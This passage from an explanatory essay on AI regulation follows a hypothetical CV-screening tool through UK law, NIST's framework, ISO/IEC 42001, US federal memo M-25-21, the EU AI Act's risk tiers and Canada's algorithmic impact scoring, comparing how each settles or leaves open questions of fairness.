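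The enforceable duties on an employer with a CV-screening tool therefore come from elsewhere. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in recruitment, and data protection law requires employers to process applicants' information fairly. In 2025 Parliament relaxed the restrictions on decisions that software makes alone, but kept people's right to contest them and to ask for a human to step in. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination. "Fair" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two laws, so an employer may satisfy one regulator but not the other.

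The ICO has shown that an existing regulator can use broadly worded law to find problems in AI products. In November 2024 it published the results of its audits of companies that provide AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them, at least in part. The general duty to process data fairly already covered software that guesses ethnicity from names, so parliamentary drafters did not need to foresee it.

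These audits are better evidence for binding open-ended standards than for the five principles, because the ICO could have carried them out without the white paper. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in 2023 that some areas, including recruitment and employment, have no dedicated regulator to apply the principles across the whole field. The Equality and Human Rights Commission said that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, while prices had risen and the government was asking it to take on AI as well. As with the FSA, the British approach may be weakened less by the wording of its principles than by a shortage of people to apply them.

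### Forbidding conduct or licensing people

Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026) presents a paper by Mingdong He, who thinks lawmakers should first ask whether a provision forbids conduct or licenses persons. Arguments about broad and detailed wording, like those about strict and lenient regulation, may distract lawmakers from this more important choice. He calls a prohibition a floor and a licensing requirement a ceiling. For example, a ban on using tools that mark down women's CVs is a floor, since anyone may build and use other tools, while a rule that nobody may sell a CV tool without official approval is a ceiling.

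This question is useful because people can answer it by reading the text, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. He applies a six-part test to each clause of the EU AI Act. Its bans on certain practices count as floors, while conformity assessment, which requires a provider to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, counts as a ceiling. He also cites evidence from the GDPR that compliance costs decline as firms get bigger, which suggests that ceilings could hurt small companies most. He accepts that licensing makes sense for medicines but argues that research on the most advanced AI doesn't meet the same conditions.

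*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) raises the same concern about small firms as He, but distinguishes less sharply between licensing and prohibition, because a company without a licence is forbidden to operate. It still argues that licensing is worse, since newcomers may never meet the conditions and established companies would face less competition.

Vague wording can do more harm in a law that requires approval before sale than in one that prohibits certain products. If the law forbids unfair hiring tools, a provider can sell its tool and defend it later with evidence of how it performed. If the law allows only tools that an official has approved as "fair", the provider has to wait until the official decides what that means, and may run out of money first. But prohibitions work only if somebody notices the violations. A rejected applicant usually can't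 tell that a tool is biased, so a check before the tool goes on sale may be the only one. Medicines pose a similar problem, because a patient who gets worse often can't tell whether the drug or the disease is to blame.

He's claim that form matters more than strictness is also too strong as a general rule. By his definitions, a complete ban on CV-screening software would be a floor and a £50 licence that officials granted to every applicant would be a ceiling, but a small provider would much prefer the licence.

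## What do detailed deployment frameworks add?

An organisation that finds principles too vague and fixed rules too rigid can adopt a procedure. Under most deployment frameworks, an employer considering a CV-screening tool has to name the person who will decide whether it is fair enough to use, test it before that decision and keep a record of the results. Few frameworks settle the fairness question themselves. Of three well-known frameworks, one is voluntary, an outside auditor can certify compliance with another, and the third binds American federal agencies.

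### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. Any organisation may use it, in any industry. It has four functions:

- *Govern*: the organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for which risks.
- *Map*: it works out what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
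- *Measure*: it tests the system for those harms.
- *Manage*: it decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most serious risks first and prepares to withdraw the system if necessary.

*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories within the functions. Each subcategory is a sentence describing a result the organisation should achieve, such as clear, documented roles for managing AI risks. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software architects, describes the framework as a process rather than a fixed set of controls.

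Most of the practical detail is in a companion playbook, which gives suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading for each subcategory. Users can pick the parts that suit them, and NIST doesn't intend the playbook as a checklist.

NIST also writes *profiles*, which adapt the framework to a technology or an industry. The generative AI profile of July 2024 covers 12 risks and would matter to the employer if the provider had built its CV tool on a large language model. One risk is confabulation, in which a model invents facts. The tool might, for example, credit an applicant with a qualification that isn't on the CV. Another risk comes from components that other companies supply. If the language model's developer updated it, applicants' scores could change even though the provider had changed nothing.

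NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still in its first version, but it now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the framework's governance categories concerns the diversity of the people who manage AI risks, so the revision could change the steps it recommends as well as its wording. If an employer's policy is to "follow the NIST framework", the next government can change the text that policy relies on.

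### The CV tool under NIST's framework

The employer first settles who is responsible for the decision. Under Govern, senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so the employer can't leave this one to a junior recruiter or to the provider. It still has to choose which executive, and the framework doesn't rule out a personnel director whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

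Under Map, the employer identifies the groups that the tool could harm. The playbook suggests looking at overlapping groups, such as older women, as well as at women and older people separately. It doesn't give a fixed list of groups. Discrimination law supplies some, but the employer would have to identify others itself, such as people who took five years out to care for a relative. It must also decide how small a group it can usefully test. If its test data include only 12 suitable women over 50, one more rejection changes that group's result by about eight percentage points.

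The framework is more specific about who should assess the system and under what conditions. People who didn't build the system should take part in assessing it, and the test conditions should resemble those in which the employer will use it. The provider's results from another company's applicants are therefore not enough. The employer might ask two experienced recruiters to judge 400 of last year's CVs without seeing the tool's scores, then compare their judgments with those scores.

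It then has to pick a measure of fairness. The playbook's examples include demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The tool from the earlier example, which shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, meets some of these measures but not others.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% | Fail |
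| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% | Pass |
| Equalised odds | Shares of qualified and of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | Fail |

An employer could record either a pass or a failure and would have followed the framework in both cases.

Under Manage, somebody decides whether deployment should go ahead, the employer documents the risks that remain, and a named person gets the power to switch the tool off. These steps settle questions that the principle of fairness leaves open. But the employer still has to decide what result would stop deployment. It might apply the five-point limit from its fairness policy, while a competitor might tolerate a gap of 20 points. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Under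 it, even the profiles that organisations write for particular uses depend on their own tolerance and resources. The framework does recommend halting a system that is causing severe harm, but an employer could easily persuade itself that a lopsided shortlist doesn't qualify.

NIST sensibly sets no error rate of its own, since hospitals, banks and carmakers use the same framework and no single rate would suit them all. NIST also can't make law, and how much inequality to accept in hiring is arguably a question for a legislature. But where no law or industry norm sets a limit, the employer's own limit applies, however lenient it is.

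### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*. This system consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records that an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation can hire an independent certification body to audit and certify the system.

To prepare, the organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its AI systems against them and studies how those systems could affect people. Then it chooses controls. An annex to the standard lists 38, on subjects such as data quality, logging and suppliers. The organisation may leave out a control if it writes down why. It must also audit itself, have its management review the results, and correct whatever goes wrong.

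The outside auditor usually reads the documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow them. Suppose the employer's procedure requires the head of recruitment to compare the selection rates of men and women every month. The auditor could ask for the last six reports, find two missing and record a *nonconformity*, which the employer would have to correct. Now suppose all six reports exist and show an impact ratio of 0.4, while the employer's own criterion allows anything above 0.3. If the employer had taken account of the law and followed its procedure, the auditor would have no obvious failure to record.

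A certificate is therefore evidence that an organisation follows a procedure, but only weak evidence that a particular product is fair. An employer choosing between CV tools should also check what the certificate covers, because a provider could certify the department that makes its chatbot and leave out the one that makes its CV tool. The organisation also pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. But the auditor has to return, normally every year, and a company that wrote its procedures only for the first visit will have few records to show at the second.

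### The American government's rules for itself

The US government has gone further by making a framework compulsory for its own agencies. The framework is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept many of its safeguards. The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it.

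The main duties apply to *high-impact* AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's civil rights, safety or access to a job. Some uses are presumed to qualify, including screening candidates for federal employment. An official who thinks a presumed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. For every high-impact use, the agency must:

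- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- give the people it affects a human review and a chance to appeal
- let users and the public give feedback

The memorandum's strictest requirements concern documentation. An impact assessment must cover the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible harms, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the person who accepts the risk must sign. Agencies add their own review procedures. According to its compliance plan, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, has a board chaired by the director that meets at least quarterly to review impact assessments and decide whether projects may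 proceed.

An agency with a CV tool would thus know who had to sign, when, and after reading which documents, but not how large a gap between men and women was too large, because M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate or disparity. Human oversight must be "suitable" and appeals must be available "when appropriate", both open-ended standards of the kind that Kaplow and Braithwaite discuss.

An agency that can't meet the requirements has to stop using the system, with two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer may also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

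### How far agencies have complied

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can check some of this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, including 445 that were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

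That figure is less damning than it looks, because agencies had started publishing these inventories in January 2026 and had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place. Some agencies may also have run the test but left the field blank. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the federal deadline for AI risk management. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide range of responses.

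| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired or moved back to pre-deployment four others |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or stopped every use that fell short |
| NASA | Had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two high-impact uses |
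| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security; Justice | Had not published updated inventories |

The compulsory framework clearly had some effect, as agencies withdrew tools and filled in fields they had left blank. But an agency could also escape all seven duties at once by removing a use's higher-risk label. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost the label and eight that had gained it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Some relabelling was probably right. The two tools the Energy Department relabelled were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, which is seldom used to make decisions about people. The Justice Department's downgrades are more concerning, since they included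 software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one, which exempted an Energy Department document-search tool from independent review even though the department didn't class the tool as high-impact. The memorandum's design may explain why waivers were rare. A waiver lifts only selected requirements, and the agency must report it to OMB and renew it yearly. A finding that a use isn't high-impact lifts all the requirements, and the agency has to send it to OMB only on request.

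Whether AI used in hiring is high-impact depends on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) advised agencies that AI for screening résumés is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and bases the decision on that review. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact, whatever the written procedure says. OPM thought agencies had been too cautious, at a time when the average federal hire took 87 days.

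Suppose a federal agency used the CV tool on 1,000 applicants and its staff read only the 150 CVs on the shortlist. The tool's output would be the only basis for rejecting the other 850, so the use would be high-impact under OPM's own test. To avoid the label honestly, staff would have to read all 1,000 CVs, and the tool would save them little time. An understaffed agency has a motive to claim that its staff read every CV, but little capacity to do so. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the Agriculture Department in October called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

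Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions in OPM's memo. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably influence who is hired, yet may escape even basic testing. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this distinction is much easier to make. Her test would also cover many more harmless tools, each of which would need an impact assessment.

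### Does the paperwork change anything?

Critics of frameworks fear that staff will treat completing the forms as the work itself. The federal evidence doesn't rule this out. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every field, but that doesn't show whether its tests were any good. FedScoop reported that Labor Department staff record their compliance on an impact assessment form, which the department keeps in a "secure repository". M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish such assessments.

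A framework can also fail to reach the people doing the work. The Pentagon has its own guidance on responsible AI, and GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten projects are too few to represent the department's 378. Still, a framework is meant to settle details like roles and meeting schedules, and GAO's report on the survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that the Pentagon's AI office define both for the forum that is supposed to resolve such problems.

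Surgery offers better evidence on checklists than AI does. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals worldwide introduced a one-page safety checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, and nearly all reported that they did. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported no significant fall in deaths in the months after 101 of these hospitals adopted them. The Ontario hospitals started with a much lower death rate, so they had less to gain. Another common explanation is that the first eight hospitals trained their teams and wanted the checklist to work, while some in Ontario just ticked the boxes. An employer that downloads NIST's playbook because a customer asked for it is probably more like the Ontario hospitals.

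Some evidence from employment suggests that making people responsible matters. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades. Where employers had put particular people or committees in charge of diversity, the share of women and Black people in management tended to rise afterwards. Diversity training had much less effect. The employers weren't chosen at random, and those that appointed someone may have been keener to change, but the result supports frameworks that name who is responsible over documents that only inform staff.

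Defenders of frameworks also point out that a written record is useful even if it doesn't change the decision to deploy. Suppose the personnel director signs an assessment showing that the tool rejects suitable women one and a half times as often as suitable men, and deploys it anyway. A rejected woman who sues may be able to obtain that document, and the employer then can't claim that nobody knew. Similarly, Brookings could use the federal inventories to count missing safeguards only because agencies had to report on each one. Nobody could have produced a similar figure for compliance with the principle "be fair".

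Voluntary frameworks can gain legal weight too. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) predicts that regulators may treat a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark of diligence. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 goes further. Under it, a company that finds and cures its own violation can have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

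The prospect of a lawsuit can also lead employers to keep less honest records. A cautious lawyer might advise an employer not to run a test whose result would look bad in court. NIST's framework partly addresses this, because organisations are supposed to document the risks they decide not to measure. An investigator would at least see that the employer had considered the test and left it out.

### Should ethics be directly actionable?

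Many researchers think more detail is needed to address the remaining gap. For example, *Moving Beyond Principles* (Burtscher and Dolata, 2026) draws on 60 academic, policy and practitioner sources to build a matrix that sorts fairness practices by who in an organisation should carry them out and how obligatory they are. With such a matrix, the employer's head of recruitment and its data team would each know which practices they were responsible for.

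Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, distrust the demand behind such work. People often ask for clearly actionable ethical rules, or for experts to supply them, to speed up the adoption of AI or win public trust. Herzog and Blank argue that meeting this demand is liable to reduce ethics to adjusting the technology. An employer with a five-point limit on the gap between men and women could have the provider tune the tool until it passed, without anyone asking whether the trainee scheme needs the qualifications that keep so many women out. Herzog and Blank want people to reason about such questions together, including those with first-hand knowledge of the subject. They propose shared platforms to support the discussion, since few organisations could manage it alone.

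Their argument is conceptual, and they give no evidence that such reflection leads to better systems. Reflection also takes time, and an employer recruiting next month needs it to end in a decision. But the employer can combine discussion with a framework. Rejected applicants, recruiters and managers could meet before the employer picks its measure of fairness, and again before it sets the gap that would stop deployment. NIST encourages organisations to consult the people a system affects, but the record would still look complete if the personnel director settled both questions alone in an afternoon.

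## How do risk tiers sort uses of AI?

Under NIST's framework, an employer decides for itself how much scrutiny its CV-screening tool deserves. Lawmakers can make that decision instead by sorting AI systems into risk tiers, with stricter duties in the higher ones. The American government has a simple version, in which a federal use of AI is either labelled "high-impact" or not. The EU and Canada have larger schemes. The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its use appears on one of the Act's lists. Canadian government officials fill in a questionnaire about a system, and the total score determines its level.

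### The CV tool under the EU AI Act

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the EU's July 2026 changes. To classify the CV tool, the provider first checks whether it is an AI system. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A tool that learned from past hiring data which CVs to score highly fits this definition. A spreadsheet that applies a recruiter's rule to add ten points for a degree probably doesn't, even if it rejects the same applicants, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act also applies to firms based outside the EU if people use the output inside it, so a London firm that used the tool's scores to fill a job in Dublin would have to comply.

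Article 5 bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine, including social scoring and, since December 2026, "nudification" apps. Scoring CVs isn't banned, but a provider could add a feature that is. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance on the bans extends this to recruitment. A provider therefore can't sell a tool that marks applicants down for seeming nervous on video. The Act also bans using biometric data, such as a face, to infer someone's race or religion. This ban wouldn't cover the British recruitment tools that inferred ethnicity from names, because a name isn't biometric data.

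A system can become high-risk through product safety law, though this route doesn't apply to a CV tool. The system must be a product in certain regulated categories, such as lifts, toys or medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require an outside body to assess it before sale. The July 2026 amendments clarify that functions which only add convenience or efficiency don't count, unless their failure would endanger people.

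The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including education, policing, border control and employment. Under employment, it includes systems intended for recruitment, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads this as including CV screening, and the Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

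A system's risk tier depends on the purpose its provider intended, as shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general chatbot sold for office work is not a recruitment tool, but an employer might paste 1,000 CVs into it and ask it to rank them. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so an employer that hoped to avoid buying a regulated product could end up responsible for documenting a system it didn't build. The chatbot's developer would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

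Some listed systems drop out again under Article 6(3), which exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar in a recruiter's notes
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, for a person to look into
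- preparing for a later assessment, such as filing CVs by vacancy

The CV tool is high-risk, even though recruiters still interview the people on its shortlist, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of *profiling*, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work. A score that predicts who would make a good trainee fits this definition, whatever the provider calls the tool.

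This exception exists because the exempt tasks all leave the judgment of the applicant to somebody else, while software that evaluates an applicant makes part of that judgment itself. A recruiter who sees "34 out of 100" beside a name is unlikely to start afresh. Without the exception, a provider could also describe almost any score as "preparatory". For harder cases, providers can consult the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

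A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and must register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified the registration but kept it for market surveillance and public accountability. These requirements are stricter than the American ones, under which an agency that decides a use isn't high-impact has to tell OMB only if asked.

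Finally, the provider checks Article 50, which requires transparency about certain kinds of AI. Among other things, people must know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A tool that only reads CVs doesn't interact with applicants, so the article doesn't apply. If the provider added a chatbot that asked applicants about gaps in their employment, Article 50 would apply in addition to the high-risk duties.

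### Why the pyramid misleads

The Commission illustrates the Act with a pyramid of four levels, which from top to bottom are unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The Act's checks are separate, so a system can have duties from several of them at once, which the pyramid makes easy to miss. Article 50 provides that its transparency duties don't affect the requirements for high-risk systems.

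The same software can fall into different risk tiers depending on where it is used, and emotion recognition is the clearest example. The Act bans it in job interviews, which puts it in the top tier. In most other settings it falls into both middle tiers, because Annex III lists it as high-risk and the deployer must also tell people that it is operating. A package of hiring software may also span several tiers.

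| What the software does | Result under the Act |
|---|---|
| Converts CVs to a standard format | Probably exempt, but the provider must document and register it |
| Scores applicants from their CVs | High-risk |
| Questions applicants in a chat and scores their answers | High-risk, with a transparency duty as well |
| Infers interviewees' emotions from video | Banned |

The bottom level is misleading too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) labels it "not regulated", but every provider and deployer of AI has to support its staff in learning how to use the technology. Before the July 2026 amendments softened this duty, they had to aim for a "sufficient level" of knowledge. Discrimination and data protection law also apply to systems at the bottom level. If the CV tool runs on a general-purpose model, that model's developer also has duties, which the pyramid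 leaves out.

### What high-risk status requires

Most of the work falls on the provider. Before selling the CV tool, it must:

- set up a process for identifying and reducing risks, and continue it throughout the tool's life
- examine its data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and act on what it finds
- test the tool against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand
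- write technical documentation, and instructions that tell the employer how accurate the tool is
- build in automatic logs, and a way for people to overrule or stop the tool
- protect the tool against errors and attacks
- run a quality management system
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark found on many European products and register the tool

It must then monitor the tool in use, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the tool if it doesn't comply.

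The employer has a shorter list. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the tool, and stop using it and alert the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk
- keep the logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the tool

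These duties settle some of the questions the employer faced at the start. It must tell applicants about the tool, and somebody must have the power to overrule the tool's result. But the Act doesn't set the cut-off or a limit on the gap between men and women. It requires test thresholds that are "appropriate to the intended purpose" and a remaining risk that somebody has "judged to be acceptable". Providers can still set very different limits, as employers can under NIST's framework, but a European authority can demand a provider's documentation and dispute the limits it chose.

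Providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Act requires an outside body to assess some other high-risk systems but explicitly not hiring tools, so only the provider has to approve the tool before sale. The Commission can change this, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether outside assessors have enough capacity.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect fundamental rights, mainly from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers that use AI to judge individual customers. Private employers are generally exempt, though the assessment might have helped job applicants. A city council that used AI to screen CVs would have to record which groups the tool could harm and what the council would do if that happened. A supermarket could use the same tool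 on ten times as many people without this assessment, though the GDPR may require a similar study of the risks to personal data.

Checking for racial bias is difficult in practice because the provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias if no other data would do, but they must keep it secure and delete it afterwards. The July 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers. An employer may therefore measure how its own results differ between ethnic groups, but the new provision doesn't require it to.

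Official European technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail, and the law presumes that a system complies if its provider has followed them. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, which might have covered how to test a hiring tool, were then still in development.

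### From voluntary guidelines to statute

Much of the Act began as ethics guidelines. In April 2019, the EU's expert group published seven voluntary requirements, which it turned into a self-assessment checklist the following year. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it included six of the seven as binding duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in 2019 | Articles of the Act | Who must act | What they must have |
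|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Provider and deployer | Built-in controls; named overseers |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Provider | Risk records; declared accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Provider | Records of where data came from and how staff prepared them |
| Transparency | 13, 26, 50 | Provider and deployer | Instructions for use; notices to people |
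| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | Provider | A check of the data for bias; an accessible product |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Nobody in particular | Nothing, since the codes of conduct are voluntary |
| Accountability | 17, 18, 47 | Provider | A quality system; a signed declaration |

The legislators specified who must meet each binding requirement and what an inspector can ask to see, and they added dates and penalties. Some of the content became narrower in the process. The Act mainly encourages attention to well-being rather than requiring it, and it reduces fairness to checking for biases that could threaten safety or fundamental rights or violate existing discrimination law. It offers little support to someone who thinks an impact ratio of 0.4 is unfair even when it is legal.

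The law firm Cobalt reports that the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties just before the first were due.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list, including hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
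| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council explained that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For the CV tool, the postponement means more than eight and a half years will separate the guidelines from the first enforceable duty. Much of that time went into writing down the details, which supports Kaplow's point that rules take more work to prepare.

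A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore stay exempt by releasing its CV tool in November 2027 and not changing the design significantly. This is unlikely to work for long, because AI improves so quickly that customers would soon want a newer tool.

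A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million over its CV tool, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. The Act sets no such maximum for skipping the fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty depends on national law.

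### Canada's points system

Canada's federal departments must score a system before they use it to make or support administrative decisions. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. A department answers them when it starts designing the system and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final result.

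The risk questions cover six areas. For example, officials must say whether the system affects disadvantaged groups, whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning while in use, how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Each answer earns points, and the total is the *raw impact score*. The last column of the table below shows invented scores for a department that wants to use the CV tool.

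| Area | Questions | Maximum points | CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 |

The other 41 questions produce a *mitigation score* of up to 77 points, ten for consulting people and 67 for safeguards such as audit trails, privacy protection and a way to challenge decisions. Only a department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

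Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs 62 points for the deduction. If it has exactly 62, the calculation is:

93 × 0.85 = 79.05

79.05 ÷ 169 = 46.8%, which is Level II

If it has 61 points, it gets no deduction:

93 ÷ 169 = 55.0%, which is Level III

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making attaches duties to each level. Some apply to every system, such as consulting lawyers, testing, monitoring the results and giving people a way to challenge decisions. Others depend on the level. After the directive's 2023 revision, the main differences were these:

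| Level | Expert review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | At least one expert | Notice and a description of how the system works | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | At least two experts | Notice and a description of how the system works | A person | Treasury Board |

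With 62 mitigation points, the department could let the tool reject applicants by itself. With 61, it would need a person to make the final decision about each of the 1,000 applicants, and the head of the department would have to approve the tool. The department might gain the missing point by holding one more consultation. The same deduction would not change the level of a system with a raw score of 70 or 110. The scheme therefore rewards safeguards most when a system's raw score is just above a boundary.

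One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how light the duties are at the lowest tier. A system that helps officers prioritize active claims had a raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the form, which put it at Level I, where it needed no peer review or public notice.

### Lists compared with scores

Before the Commission adds a use to Annex III, it must consider how widely people use such systems, how much those affected depend on the outcome, how much weaker they are than the deployer, and how easily the result can be reversed. Canada's form includes many of the same factors, but a Canadian department assesses them for each system, while the EU assesses them once for a whole class of systems. Canada's score resembles the formula for pilots' fitness in Diver's example.

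A list makes the outcome easier to predict than a questionnaire does. Before writing any code, a start-up planning a CV filter can learn from one line of Annex III that its product will be high-risk. A Canadian department can't calculate its score until it knows where the data will come from and what safeguards it can put in place. The questionnaire also changes. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 about mitigation, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team behind the assessment calls it a work in progress and has altered the scoring over the years. The EU's list has been steadier, although its dates have changed.

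Scoring leaves more room to distinguish between cases. A café that used the CV tool on 12 applicants would be in the same European tier as a bank that used it on 100,000. Scoring can also deal with a use that nobody foresaw. Software that chooses tenants for private landlords isn't in Annex III unless it evaluates the tenants' creditworthiness. The Commission could add it, since essential private services are already one of the eight areas, but the EU would have to amend the Act to add a use outside all eight.

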